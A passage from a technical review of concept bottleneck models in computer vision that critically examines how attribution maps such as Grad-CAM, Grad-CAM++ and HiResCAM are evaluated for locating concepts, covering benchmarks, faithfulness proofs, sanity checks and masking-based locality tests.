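Training includes an entropy loss that makes the maps sparse, alongside losses for the class and concept labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. RIVAL-10 includes outlines for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail", so they could measure how much of a map falls inside the attribute's outline.

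If B is the highlighted area and M the true area, the usual overlap measure is intersection over union, and Zhang and colleagues add a compact version:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|B\cap M|}{|B\cup M|},\qquad \mathrm{C\text{-}IoU}=\frac{|B\cap M|}{|B|}$$

Compact IoU is the share of the highlighted area that falls on the attribute, so it doesn't penalise a map for missing most of the attribute. If a horn covers 100 pixels and a map highlights 20 of them and nothing else, its IoU is 0.2 and its compact IoU is 1. A map that highlights the whole horn and another 100 pixels around it scores 0.5 on both.

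The main competing model was CCS, which Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues presented in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and which Zhang and colleagues call "CSS" in their results. CCS doesn't produce maps, so Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for it, as they did for PCBM.

| Model and source of maps | Concept IoU (%) | Concept compact IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
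| PCBM, ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 6.16 | 21.61 |
| PCBM, transformer, Grad-CAM | 4.65 | 13.87 |
| CCS, transformer, Grad-CAM | 17.13 | 39.32 |
| SL-CBM, transformer, own maps | 16.21 | 44.57 |

Zhang and colleagues write that SL-CBM surpasses the other methods when outlines are available. For concept maps, it does so only on compact IoU. CCS scored slightly higher on ordinary IoU and on the Dice coefficient (25.76% to 24.44%), a related overlap measure. Compact IoU favours small maps, and SL-CBM is the model trained with a sparsity loss, so its advantage may come from highlighting less of the image rather than from finding more of the attribute.

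### Keeping only what the map highlights

Zhang and colleagues also used three measures that don't need outlines. They multiply the image by the map, which dims everything the map doesn't highlight, and run the model again. Let $p_i$ be the class probability for the original image and $o_i$ the probability for the dimmed one. Average Drop and Average Gain are

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,p_i-o_i)}{p_i},\qquad \mathrm{AG}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,o_i-p_i)}{1-p_i}$$

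Average Increase is the percentage of images for which $o_i$ is higher than $p_i$. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the gain is 50%, because the rise covers half the distance to 1. A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase and Average Gain.

On RIVAL-10, SL-CBM's concept maps had the best Average Gain, at 13.36% against 10.53% for CCS. PCBM on a transformer had the best Average Drop, at 0.55% against SL-CBM's 3.65%, and the best Average Increase, at 65.38% against 47.87%. Zhang and colleagues give most weight to Average Gain because a useless map can do well on the other two metrics. For example, a map that highlights almost the whole image dims almost nothing, so the probability hardly drops. They observe that the Grad-CAM maps of transformer-based CBMs often highlight the whole image, which may explain some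 of PCBM's good results.

These measures provide little information about individual concepts, because Zhang and colleagues define them using the probability of the class. Under their more specific definition of locality, masking the image with the map for "horn" should make "horn" the model's top concept, but they don't report how often this happens. SL-CBM's Average Gain was also nearly the same for concept maps (13.36%) and class maps (13.58%).

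Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on CUB that didn't depend on maps. They replaced predicted concepts with their true values, which improved species predictions for SL-CBM but made them worse for PCBM and CCS. They credit SL-CBM's locality, but its concept predictions were also much more accurate, at 83.7% compared with 69.4% for PCBM and 59.2% for CCS. A strong concept loss could make corrections useful without changing which image regions the model uses. The ablation in the main paper varies the sparsity loss and a contrastive loss but doesn't remove the convolution or the cross-attention, so it can't show which explanation is right.

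### Maps from altered images

In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present GenCBM, a model for medical images that makes concept maps by generating new images. An encoder converts each image into a code for StyleGAN, an image-generating network, and GenCBM predicts the concepts from this code.

To map a concept, GenCBM shifts the code in the direction that strengthens or weakens the concept and generates a counterfactual, a version of the image with more or less of that concept. The map shows where the counterfactual differs from the image generated from the original code. A small shift may change too little to see, and a large one may also change other concepts, so Fang and colleagues use a series of increasingly large shifts. For each shift, they make a mask of the pixels that changed most, then keep the pixels that appear in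 at least five masks.

This kind of map lets a doctor look at the altered image and judge whether the change resembles the concept. But it may not show how the model recognised the concept, because the generator determines where the change appears, while the encoder determines which pixels are used to compute the code. For example, if patients with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, the encoder could infer an enlarged heart from the pacemaker, and the generator could still draw a larger heart. The map would then highlight the heart, although the evidence came from the pacemaker.

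GenCBM predicted concepts about as well as its rivals. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63% on skin images. On chest x-rays, GenCBM and the vanilla CBM both scored 39%. Fang and colleagues judge the maps only by example pictures. They describe the vanilla CBM's Grad-CAM maps as coarse and their own maps as the most accurate and detailed. The skin dataset includes annotations of where the concepts are, so they could have measured the maps' accuracy on those images.

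Their procedure also accounts for some of the detail. For each shift, it marks at most about the top 5% of the pixels. With ten shifts, the final map could cover no more than about 10% of the image, however large the concept is. A Grad-CAM map has no such limit, so it will tend to look coarser beside one of these maps, even when both are centred on the same place.

Fang and colleagues also used Grad-CAM for ProtoCBM, instead of its own prototype maps, so their pictures don't compare GenCBM's maps with those prototype maps. They found that ProtoCBM's Grad-CAM maps were more focused than the vanilla CBM's but often highlighted background noise or irrelevant features. They showed only a few pictures, and used medical images rather than bird photographs, but the results suggest that Grad-CAM and prototype maps can give different impressions of the same model.

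### Shrinking the map around its peak

People group things by what they look like and by where they are. From this observation, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, argue that an explanation needs "localization interpretability" as well as named concepts. Their model, Loc-CBM, computes a map for each concept, finds its peak and multiplies the map by a mask that fades with distance from the peak:

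$$m(u,v)=\exp\Big(-\frac{(u-\mu_x)^2+(v-\mu_y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The mask peaks at $(\mu_x,\mu_y)$, and σ sets its width. Training gradually reduces σ. A cell three steps from the peak keeps 96% of its value when σ is 10 and about 1% when σ is 1. The model averages the masked map to get the concept value, and another loss trains the unmasked map to resemble the masked one.

The concept value thus comes almost entirely from the cells around the peak. At the level of the feature map, Loc-CBM's map shows what the prediction used more directly than ProtoCBM's average of ten prototypes does. Accuracy on CUB was 76.1%, close to the 76.7% of an ordinary network.

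However, the mask follows the peak wherever it is. If the model predicts "white belly" from the head when the mask begins to shrink, the mask will tend to keep the head and discard the belly. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can struggle to find the right features when classes are very similar or the data contain spurious correlations, and CUB has both problems. They also note that some concepts, such as a background, don't fit in a small region.

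They measured location on CUB with a "keypoint alignment error", which compares a concept's map with the same map after masking around the annotated part. A low error means that little of the map lies far from the part. The error fell from 6.892 for the same model without the mask to 0.959 for Loc-CBM. Weaker maps could explain some of this drop, because the error also depends on how strong the map is. A blank map would have an error of zero, since masking it changes nothing.

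The total activation of Loc-CBM's maps fell by a third, from 3.902 to 2.604. If the error is a squared difference, like the training loss, weakening every cell by a third would reduce it from 6.892 to about 3.1 without changing the maps' shape or position. The rest of the reduction must come from changes in shape or position. Counting how often a map's peak fell on the right part would show how much the position had improved.

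Wan and colleagues also asked 20 people, including bird enthusiasts and engineers, to rate the explanations, and satisfaction rose from 0.153 to 0.317. People may well prefer a small, clear region to a diffuse one, but their ratings can't show that the model used the region.

### Training on location directly

The CBM of Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, includes a Grad-CAM calculation in its training loss. They use CLIP, the model that matches images with text, to estimate which concepts belong to each patch of an image, and they learn one prototype per concept with its help. They then compute how much each cell contributes to a concept:

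$$V_{k,hw}=\sum_{d}F_{hw,d}\cdot\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'}\frac{\partial l_k}{\partial F_{h'w',d}}$$

Here F is the feature map with H by W cells, d is the channel and $l_k$ is the concept score. This is Grad-CAM without removing negative values. The loss pulls these contributions towards the prototype's map. Jeon and colleagues evaluate the result by comparing Grad-CAM maps with annotated parts, so the test measures nearly the same quantity that the loss optimizes.

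Because the model uses average pooling and a linear layer, training it to move these contributions changes which cells the score comes from, not just how the map looks. But it doesn't have to change which pixels the score comes from, because a deep network can carry information about the head into a cell over the belly, where the linear layer can use it. Grad-CAM would then place the evidence for "white belly" on the belly even though the model was still using the head. ProtoCBM's cross-layer and cross-image losses are meant to prevent this. Saralajew and colleagues use small patches, which rule out such long-distance transfer.

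On CUB, the highlighted area contained the right part in 72.4% of cases, compared with 65.3% for the Label-free CBM. At least some of this gain comes from larger highlighted areas, which are more likely to contain the part by chance. Coverage of the annotated box rose from 37.6% to 51.2% while IoU rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%, which means the highlighted area grew, by roughly three quarters if the averages are typical of single images. On photographs of cars, IoU rose from 18.2% to 30.4%, so larger areas alone don't explain the improvement there.

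A map that always highlights the centre of the image could also do well on these measures. In *READ* (2026), a study of attribution maps for video, such a map scored well on location because annotated objects tend to be near the centre of the frame.

Jeon and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on Grad-CAM. When they blanked out the annotated box in CUB images, their model's concept scores kept 79% of their value on average, compared with 87% for the Label-free CBM. Their model therefore depends more on the right region, but its scores kept most of their value without it, so the result is more modest than the Grad-CAM figures suggest.

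Another way to train on location is to obtain boxes from an object detector. One project used GroundingDINO, which draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, to find regions for concepts such as "black head". It then fine-tuned the concept predictor with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{saliency outside the box}-\text{saliency inside the box}+0.5\big)$$

Saliency here means the strength of an attribution map such as Grad-CAM. The loss reaches zero when the saliency inside the box exceeds the saliency outside by 0.5. In the project's most prominent example, the IoU between the map and the box rose from 0.111 to 0.580.

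That figure appears to describe a single example, and the average effect was much smaller. After fine-tuning all the CUB concepts, the ratio of saliency inside the box to saliency outside it rose only from 1.217 to 1.263, and species accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.3%. Fine-tuning "black head" alone raised its ratio from 1.252 to 1.599 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The project's explanation for the drop in accuracy is that some concepts had been identifying the species rather than the named feature. This is plausible and would mean the training had changed the model's reasoning, but an ordinary trade-off between two losses could cause the same drop.

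Using boxes in training doesn't ensure better maps, because a box can confirm that a concept is present without training the model to use that region. VLG-CBM, which Jeon and colleagues tested for comparison, uses boxes from an object detector to help supervise its concept predictions. On CUB, its highlighted area contained the right part in only 53.8% of cases, a lower rate than that of the Label-free CBM, which uses no boxes.

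The boxes may also be wrong. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports that vision-language models, which include CLIP, often fail to locate detailed part concepts and produce noisy or incomplete regions. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that CLIP can also be wrong about whether a concept is present. A CBM trained to match such regions can learn their errors, and its location score will still rise if the same detector supplies the evaluation boxes.

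## Whether a Grad-CAM map shows what the model used

If the map for "grey forehead" peaks on a bird's belly, the model may have used the belly, or the map may misrepresent the model. A location score can't show which explanation is right because it compares the map with the bird, not with the model's calculation. For one common CBM design, algebra shows that Grad-CAM divides the concept score exactly among the cells of the feature map, which partly answers whether the map shows what the model used. Most of the remaining doubt concerns other designs and the step from the cells back to the photograph.

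### When the map adds up to the score

Suppose a CBM averages each channel of its last feature map and passes the averages to a linear layer. If $w_{ck}$ is the weight of channel k for concept c and $b_c$ is a constant term, the bias, the concept score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Raising any cell of channel k by one unit raises the score by $w_{ck}/Z$. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell of the channel, and Grad-CAM's average of the gradients loses nothing: $\alpha_k = w_{ck}/Z$. Before step 4 removes the negative values, the map is

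$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{ck}A^k_{ij}$$

Adding up all the cells gives

$$\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}=\sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=s_c-b_c$$

In the earlier 2-by-2 example, the map values of 1 and 1.5 add up to the score of 2.5 because the example has no bias. With a bias of −0.5, the score would be 2, but the map would still add up to 2.5 because the bias is not assigned to any cell.

The Grad-CAM map is correct here because each value equals how much the score falls when that cell is set to zero. The right total isn't enough to make a map faithful, since a map that gave all four cells 0.625 would also add up to 2.5.

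*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets and DenseNets among the networks with this design. The vanilla CBM, as Huang and colleagues describe it, also averages its last feature map before predicting the concepts. If its concept predictor is a single linear layer, plain Grad-CAM on that feature map is exact for all five convolutional backbones in their benchmark.

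### Negative evidence and Grad-CAM++

Step 4 can make the map's total differ from the score. In the three-channel version of the example, no map value is negative, so the two still match. If the third channel's concept weight were −4 instead of −2, the bottom-right cell would be −0.5 and the score would be 0.5. Step 4 would set that cell to zero, so the map would show only the 1 at the top left, which is twice the score.

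Grad-CAM++ departs further from the score. For a network with average pooling and a linear layer, its formula reduces, up to a factor shared by all channels, to the channel weight

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w_{ck})}{2+t_k}$$

where $t_k$ is the channel's contribution to the score, $w_{ck}$ times its average. A network with hundreds of channels usually gets only a small contribution from each, so the denominators are all close to 2. The result is then nearly the same as Grad-CAM with every negatively weighted channel deleted.

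That deletion is why the two methods peaked in opposite corners in the three-channel example. Grad-CAM's peak was the correct one, because zeroing the top-left cell lowers the score by 1, while zeroing the bottom-right cell lowers it by only 0.5. A concept layer that has to tell grey foreheads from white ones is likely to use negative weights, so the two methods could well disagree there too.

### Networks that weight each position separately

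VGG networks pass every cell of their last feature map to fully connected layers instead of averaging the cells. These layers have a separate weight for each position, so the gradient can differ from cell to cell within a channel. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, which mixes cells that the model uses with cells that it doesn't use.

For example, take one channel with a 4 at the top left and a 4 at the bottom right, and a model that gives the top-left cell a weight of 1 and the others 0. The score is 4 and comes entirely from the top left. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 1. HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

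$$H_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM matches the model's calculation whenever a single fully connected layer follows the last convolution. With average pooling, HiResCAM produces the same map as Grad-CAM. With several fully connected layers, neither method is guaranteed to match the calculation.

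To measure the difference, they trained ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, with the average pooling removed, to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. They then computed the distance between each method's map and each location's calculated contribution. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction. Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. Birds had the second-largest distance on both networks, at 2.69 and 2.76.

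Although Grad-CAM is the less faithful method, its maps overlapped slightly better with the outlines of the objects. Its average IoU was 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the highlighted area beyond what the model used, which happens to cover more of the object. For birds, however, HiResCAM had the higher overlap on both networks.

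When Draelos and Carin showed crowdworkers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, the workers also preferred Grad-CAM. For birds, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused on the object in 61% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%.

### A network with a hidden strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that can't use the bottom of an image. They modified VGG16 so that its last feature map has 14 by 14 cells, and kept every weight from the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer at zero. They traced the connections back to the image and found that the lowest 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect the prediction. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

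They tested it on two sets of 100 images. Each image contains two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one mostly in the hidden strip. They made one set by joining two photographs and the other with an image generator. For each map Λ, they computed

$$\mu=\frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{hidden}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2}$$

where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. A faithful map should score zero.

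| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the score uses squares, 22.7% isn't the share of the map's total that falls in the hidden strip. An evenly spread map would score about 49%, the square root of 0.24. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better than this, but both highlighted an animal the network could not have used. The test was deliberately hard, since the second animal activates the same channels as the first. Similarly, in bird images, a white throat may activate the channels a model uses for "white belly".

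Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value in a hidden half of the image is above zero wherever the image isn't black. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because random weights produce positive and negative map values equally often, and removing the negative ones leaves a positive average almost anywhere.

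The experiment applies most directly to Grad-CAM maps of CBMs built on VGG. Furby and colleagues built such CBMs but didn't use Grad-CAM. The experiment doesn't establish that a CBM with average pooling has the same fault, because average pooling gives every cell of a channel the same weight and so can't exclude the bottom rows in this way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave networks like ResNet to future work.

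### From feature cells to pixels

HiResCAM had a different problem in the same experiment. Its enlarged map was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was hidden from the network, so the map also left out a band of pixels that the network could use.

A cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, is much larger than the square the cell occupies on the enlarged map. The lowest row of cells that the restricted network uses is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image, but pixels as far down as row 170 can affect it. The evidence in a cell can therefore come from about 98 pixels from its centre, more than twice the 45-pixel margin of the trustworthiness score. In ResNets, the receptive field of a cell in the last layer is wider than a 224-pixel image.

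These are outer limits, and pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge. Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. That may be a reasonable approximation, but their proof doesn't cover it, because the guarantee for HiResCAM, like the exact sum for Grad-CAM, applies to cells, not to individual pixels.

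This leaves two explanations for a misplaced map even when Grad-CAM is exact. If the cells over the belly supply most of the score for "grey forehead", the network may have detected something on the belly, or its earlier layers may have carried information about the head into those cells. In the example that opens the 2024 paper, blanking out the head hardly changed the prediction, which favours the first explanation for that photograph.

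Transformers make the problem worse because their attention layers let every cell take in information from every patch of the image. If a transformer-based CBM averages its final cells and applies a linear layer, the Grad-CAM values still add up to the score by the same algebra. But a cell over the tail may hold information about the forehead, so a map that divides the score exactly among the cells could have almost no connection with the layout of the bird.

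Other transformers predict from a separate summary vector, often called the class token, instead of an average. The final cells then have no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero. A usable Grad-CAM map has to come from an earlier layer. Attention and other nonlinear steps lie between that layer and the score, so the exact-sum result no longer applies. The main text of the 2024 paper doesn't specify which layer supplied the transformer maps. The near-chance scores of the older CBMs on transformers could therefore come from models that use the wrong regions, from cells that no longer represent their positions, or from an unsuitable choice of layer.

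### Randomizing the network

Another way to test an attribution method is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. If a method gives much the same map after the network has lost everything it learned, the map can't explain what the network learned.

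In a separate test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a mapping method depends on the relation between images and labels, its maps for these networks should differ from its maps for a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps look like the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception-v3, even though the signs of the values were now unrelated to those in the original map. They conclude that judging maps by eye alone can be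 misleading.

Grad-CAM's result depended on the similarity measure. On Inception-v3, SSIM, which compares visual structure, rated its maps about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them look somewhat alike.

The failure of Guided Grad-CAM weakens the evidence about training labels. Furby and colleagues used the method for their chest x-rays, and Heidemann and colleagues used it for one of their three checks on 3D shapes. This makes the x-ray results somewhat less convincing, although edge tracing alone would not explain why the instance-level maps differed between concepts. The shapes result is less affected because the other two checks did not need a map.

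*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how general the randomization results are. It uses images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one model to predict the digit and another to predict the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random model's maps. Whether a method passes depends partly on the images and the task. When a method fails on single-object images, its maps may look the same before and after randomization because there is only one thing to highlight.

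This criticism is a reason to test attribution methods on birds and bird concepts instead of relying on results from other data. The two-object design would also suit CBMs, because researchers could train a predictor on images where they control which object determines each concept.

A randomization test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't establish that the method is right. Grad-CAM passed such a test in 2018 and still highlighted the hidden strip in 2024. The same limit applies to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a vision transformer with built-in patch maps. The maps changed substantially when the model's layers were randomized from the deepest to the shallowest, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The change shows that the maps depend on the learned weights, but they could still put the evidence in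 the wrong patch.

### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

The largest comparison with human experts, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and LRP. For each combination of method and architecture, it used an ensemble of 30 networks trained to recognise findings in the CheXpert x-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to measure how well people agree.

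The measures were IoU, which measures overlap, and hit rate, the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the outline. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination. According to the July 2022 version of the preprint, its average IoU across the findings was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for atelectasis and consolidation.

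The networks recognised support devices, such as pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's peak was inside the device's outline in only 35.7% of cases. Saporta and colleagues counted only x-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, so wrong predictions can't explain the misses.

They acknowledge that the networks or the attribution method could be at fault. Their other results don't show which. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. It did better when the network was more confident, which suggests that the network also matters. If they kept DenseNet's usual average pooling and linear layer, plain Grad-CAM divided each network's score exactly among its cells. In that case, the errors must come from the network's use of the image, the step from cells to pixels, or the removal of negative values.

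Ensembles also located all ten findings better than the best single network when scored by IoU, and six of the ten when scored by hit rate. Part of the location error therefore varies between training runs.

Good agreement with radiologists doesn't prove that Grad-CAM maps are faithful either. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and tumour outlines on 912 CT images, with the peak in the right place 91% of the time. The model may well have used the tumours, but a method that tends to highlight compact, unusual spots would also score well, even if the model had used something else.

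Draelos and Carin argue against judging an attribution method by how well its maps overlap with an object. If a model recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. They accept using overlap to judge a network once the method has been mathematically proven faithful to that kind of network. The trustworthiness score can likewise be read as a property of a CBM only if Grad-CAM has been proven faithful to that kind of CBM.

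*MedicalPatchNet* presents a self-explaining, patch-based model for chest x-rays that needs no separate attribution method. On the ten findings outlined by radiologists, the model's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. The loss in accuracy was much smaller than for the bird model of Saralajew and colleagues, perhaps because many x-ray findings are recognisable within a patch.

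### Model and map-maker in the 2024 benchmark

ProtoCBM differs from the vanilla CBM in the benchmark in both its model and the method used to produce its maps. On ResNet-18, even without its extra losses, it scores 44.6% against the vanilla CBM's 22.6%, a lead of 22 points. The published table doesn't show how much of that lead comes from each change. If ProtoCBM had scored 30% with Grad-CAM++ maps, about 7 points would come from the model and 15 from the maps. If it had scored 44%, nearly all of the lead would come from the model.

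The comparison between PCBM and the vanilla CBM is fairer, because both received Grad-CAM++ maps on the same backbones. Grad-CAM++ could still distort one model's maps more than the other's if their concept layers use negative weights to different degrees. The problem of comparing different kinds of maps recurred in 2026, when Zhang and colleagues compared SL-CBM's own maps with Grad-CAM maps of competing models.

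Huang and colleagues used the best-scoring method of the Grad-CAM family for the older models, so they can't have created the gap between those models and their own by choosing a weak method.

Choosing the method with the highest score assumes that a map highlighting the right part of the image shows what the model used. But the benchmark is meant to test whether the models use that part. In the experiments of Draelos and Carin, the same rule would have selected Grad-CAM over the more faithful HiResCAM.

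The vanilla CBM on convolutional backbones did not need such a selection. With a linear concept layer, plain Grad-CAM gives the exact contribution of each cell and Grad-CAM++ doesn't, so any points the model gained from the switch to Grad-CAM++ came from the map. Its scores with exact maps would presumably be lower than the published ones. That would strengthen the claim that the older models do badly, but it would make the published numbers less reliable as measurements of those models.

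Using Grad-CAM++ for ProtoCBM as well would not be a fair test, even though all the maps would then come from the same method. ProtoCBM scores each prototype by its best-matching cell, so a small change to any other cell has no effect on the score. Grad-CAM++ would turn the gradient at that one cell into a weight for a whole channel and could highlight cells that the model did not use for the prediction. This may partly explain why Fang and colleagues saw background noise in ProtoCBM's Grad-CAM maps.

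A fairer comparison would apply the same definition to both models: the amount that each cell contributes to the concept score. For a CBM with average pooling, this is Grad-CAM before step 4. For ProtoCBM, one would add each prototype's contribution to the single cell where it found its best match:

$$C_{uv}=\sum_{j:\,(u_j,v_j)=(u,v)}\omega_{cj}\,a_j$$

Here $(u_j,v_j)$ is the cell that best matches prototype j, and the sum runs over all 2,000 prototypes instead of the top ten. Each map sums to the concept score minus its bias. In the earlier example with two prototypes and three cells, this map would highlight cells A and C, which the prediction used, and leave cell B at zero.

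The comparison should also include the same networks with randomized weights as a control, which would show how much of a 22.6% score comes from the cropping of the photographs and the shape of the maps. Training every model several times, as Huang and colleagues did for ProtoCBM, would show which differences exceed chance.

Even then, the two models' maps would mean slightly different things. In a CBM with average pooling, removing a cell lowers the score by exactly that cell's contribution. In ProtoCBM, when the best-matching cell is removed, the next-best match replaces it. If a prototype has a similarity of 0.9 in one cell and 0.6 in another, removing the better cell lowers the score by only 0.3 times the prototype's weight, although the map gives that cell the full 0.9. Neither map shows how the pixels affect the cells. Hiding part of the photograph and running the model again avoids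 both problems, because it requires no map and works the same way for both models.

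## Testing concept predictions by altering the image

A masking test hides a region of the photograph, runs the model again and measures how much the concept prediction changes. If $M_R(x)$ is image x with region R blanked out, the effect on concept c is

$$\Delta_c(R)=g_c(x)-g_c(M_R(x))$$

An attribution map estimates how much each region of an unaltered image contributed to the concept prediction. A masking test measures how the prediction changes when the pixels are altered, so its result also depends on how the pixels affect the feature cells, which Grad-CAM leaves uncertain.

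Masking one region can miss evidence that the model uses. Suppose a model's score for "white belly" is the larger of two values, 0.9 from the belly and 0.9 from the bird's head, which identifies the species. Blanking either region alone leaves the score at 0.9, and only blanking both lowers it. The test measures whether the score depends on a region when the rest of the image is visible, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the model ignores that region.

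### The patch-drop experiment

Huang and colleagues used a masking test to check whether ProtoCBM's concepts come from the right regions. For each of the ten groups of concepts that share a body region, they blacked out that region by setting its pixels to zero. They measured concept accuracy before and after masking, for the full ProtoCBM and for the base version without the three alignment losses.

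The two versions had similar accuracy on intact photographs. When the related regions were blanked out, the full model's accuracy fell much further than the base version's. Huang and colleagues show this in a chart and call the fall significant without stating its size. They conclude that more of the full model's concepts come from the related regions.

This is better evidence for the alignment losses than the trustworthiness score is, because the losses act directly on the maps that the score evaluates, while the patch-drop experiment needs no map. But both versions of the model use prototypes, and the experiment includes none of the older CBMs, so it can't show whether prototypes improve on average pooling. It also has no control that blacks out an unrelated part, so accuracy could have fallen further because the alignment losses made the model more sensitive to black patches anywhere.

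Accuracy is hard to interpret here because the label remains "white belly" even when the mask hides the belly. A model that responded perfectly would answer "absent" for every concept of the hidden part and get only the "present" labels wrong. If 10% of the labels were "present", its accuracy would still be 90%. A black patch can also look like black feathers, and a model that then predicts "black belly" loses accuracy because the mask added evidence rather than removing it.

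### Locality and local regions

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) developed a wider set of tests, including a masking test with the control that the patch-drop experiment lacks. They define the local region $\mathcal{L}_c(x)$ of concept c in image x as a minimal set of features, here pixels, that is enough to predict the concept fully. For "red fruit", the local region lies entirely in the foreground. A concept predictor respects locality if its prediction depends only on the local region. If a concept describes the whole image, nothing lies outside its local region, so every predictor respects locality.

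The definition works only if "predict the concept" means predicting what is actually in the image. With class-level labels, a patch of the head that identifies the species also predicts the label "white belly" perfectly, so the head would count as a local region for that label. Raman and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by using annotated locations of parts and objects.

They distinguish locality from concept leakage, which concerns extra information in a concept's value. They also argue that a predictor can violate locality even when the data contain no shortcut. To test this, they generated images with one, two, four or eight fixed positions, each holding either a triangle or a square. Every position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent, so the shape at one position doesn't help predict the shape at another.

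### Searching for the worst change

Their first metric, locality leakage, is the largest change in a concept prediction that someone could cause without touching the local region. Despite the name, it doesn't measure concept leakage. For one image and k concepts, it is

$$h_{\mathrm{leak}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_c(x')-g_c(x)\big|$$

where x′ must match x at every pixel in $\mathcal{L}_c(x)$ and may differ anywhere else. Raman and colleagues search for the worst x′ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the permitted pixels in the direction that changes the prediction most.

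They trained convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers on the shapes. All of them reached perfect concept accuracy, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for every seven-layer model. Leakage at seven layers was still about 1.0 when they held the number of parameters or the receptive field size constant, so they attribute the increase to depth.

Depth did not have the same effect in fully connected networks. With five units per layer, average leakage fell from 0.63 with one layer to 0.49 with three, but the standard deviations were at least 0.30. Changes to training didn't solve the problem either. Models trained for 30 or more epochs had perfect accuracy but leakage of at least 0.9, and strong weight decay reduced leakage to 0.5 but also reduced accuracy. With adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training data, leakage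 was still between 0.6 and 0.9.

A leakage of 1 means that, for every concept, some pattern outside the local region can reverse a fully confident prediction. It doesn't show that the model uses that area on ordinary images, because the formula allows x′ to look like nothing in the training data. Raman and colleagues also tried a version that penalises distance from the original image, and still found slightly altered images with leakage near 1.

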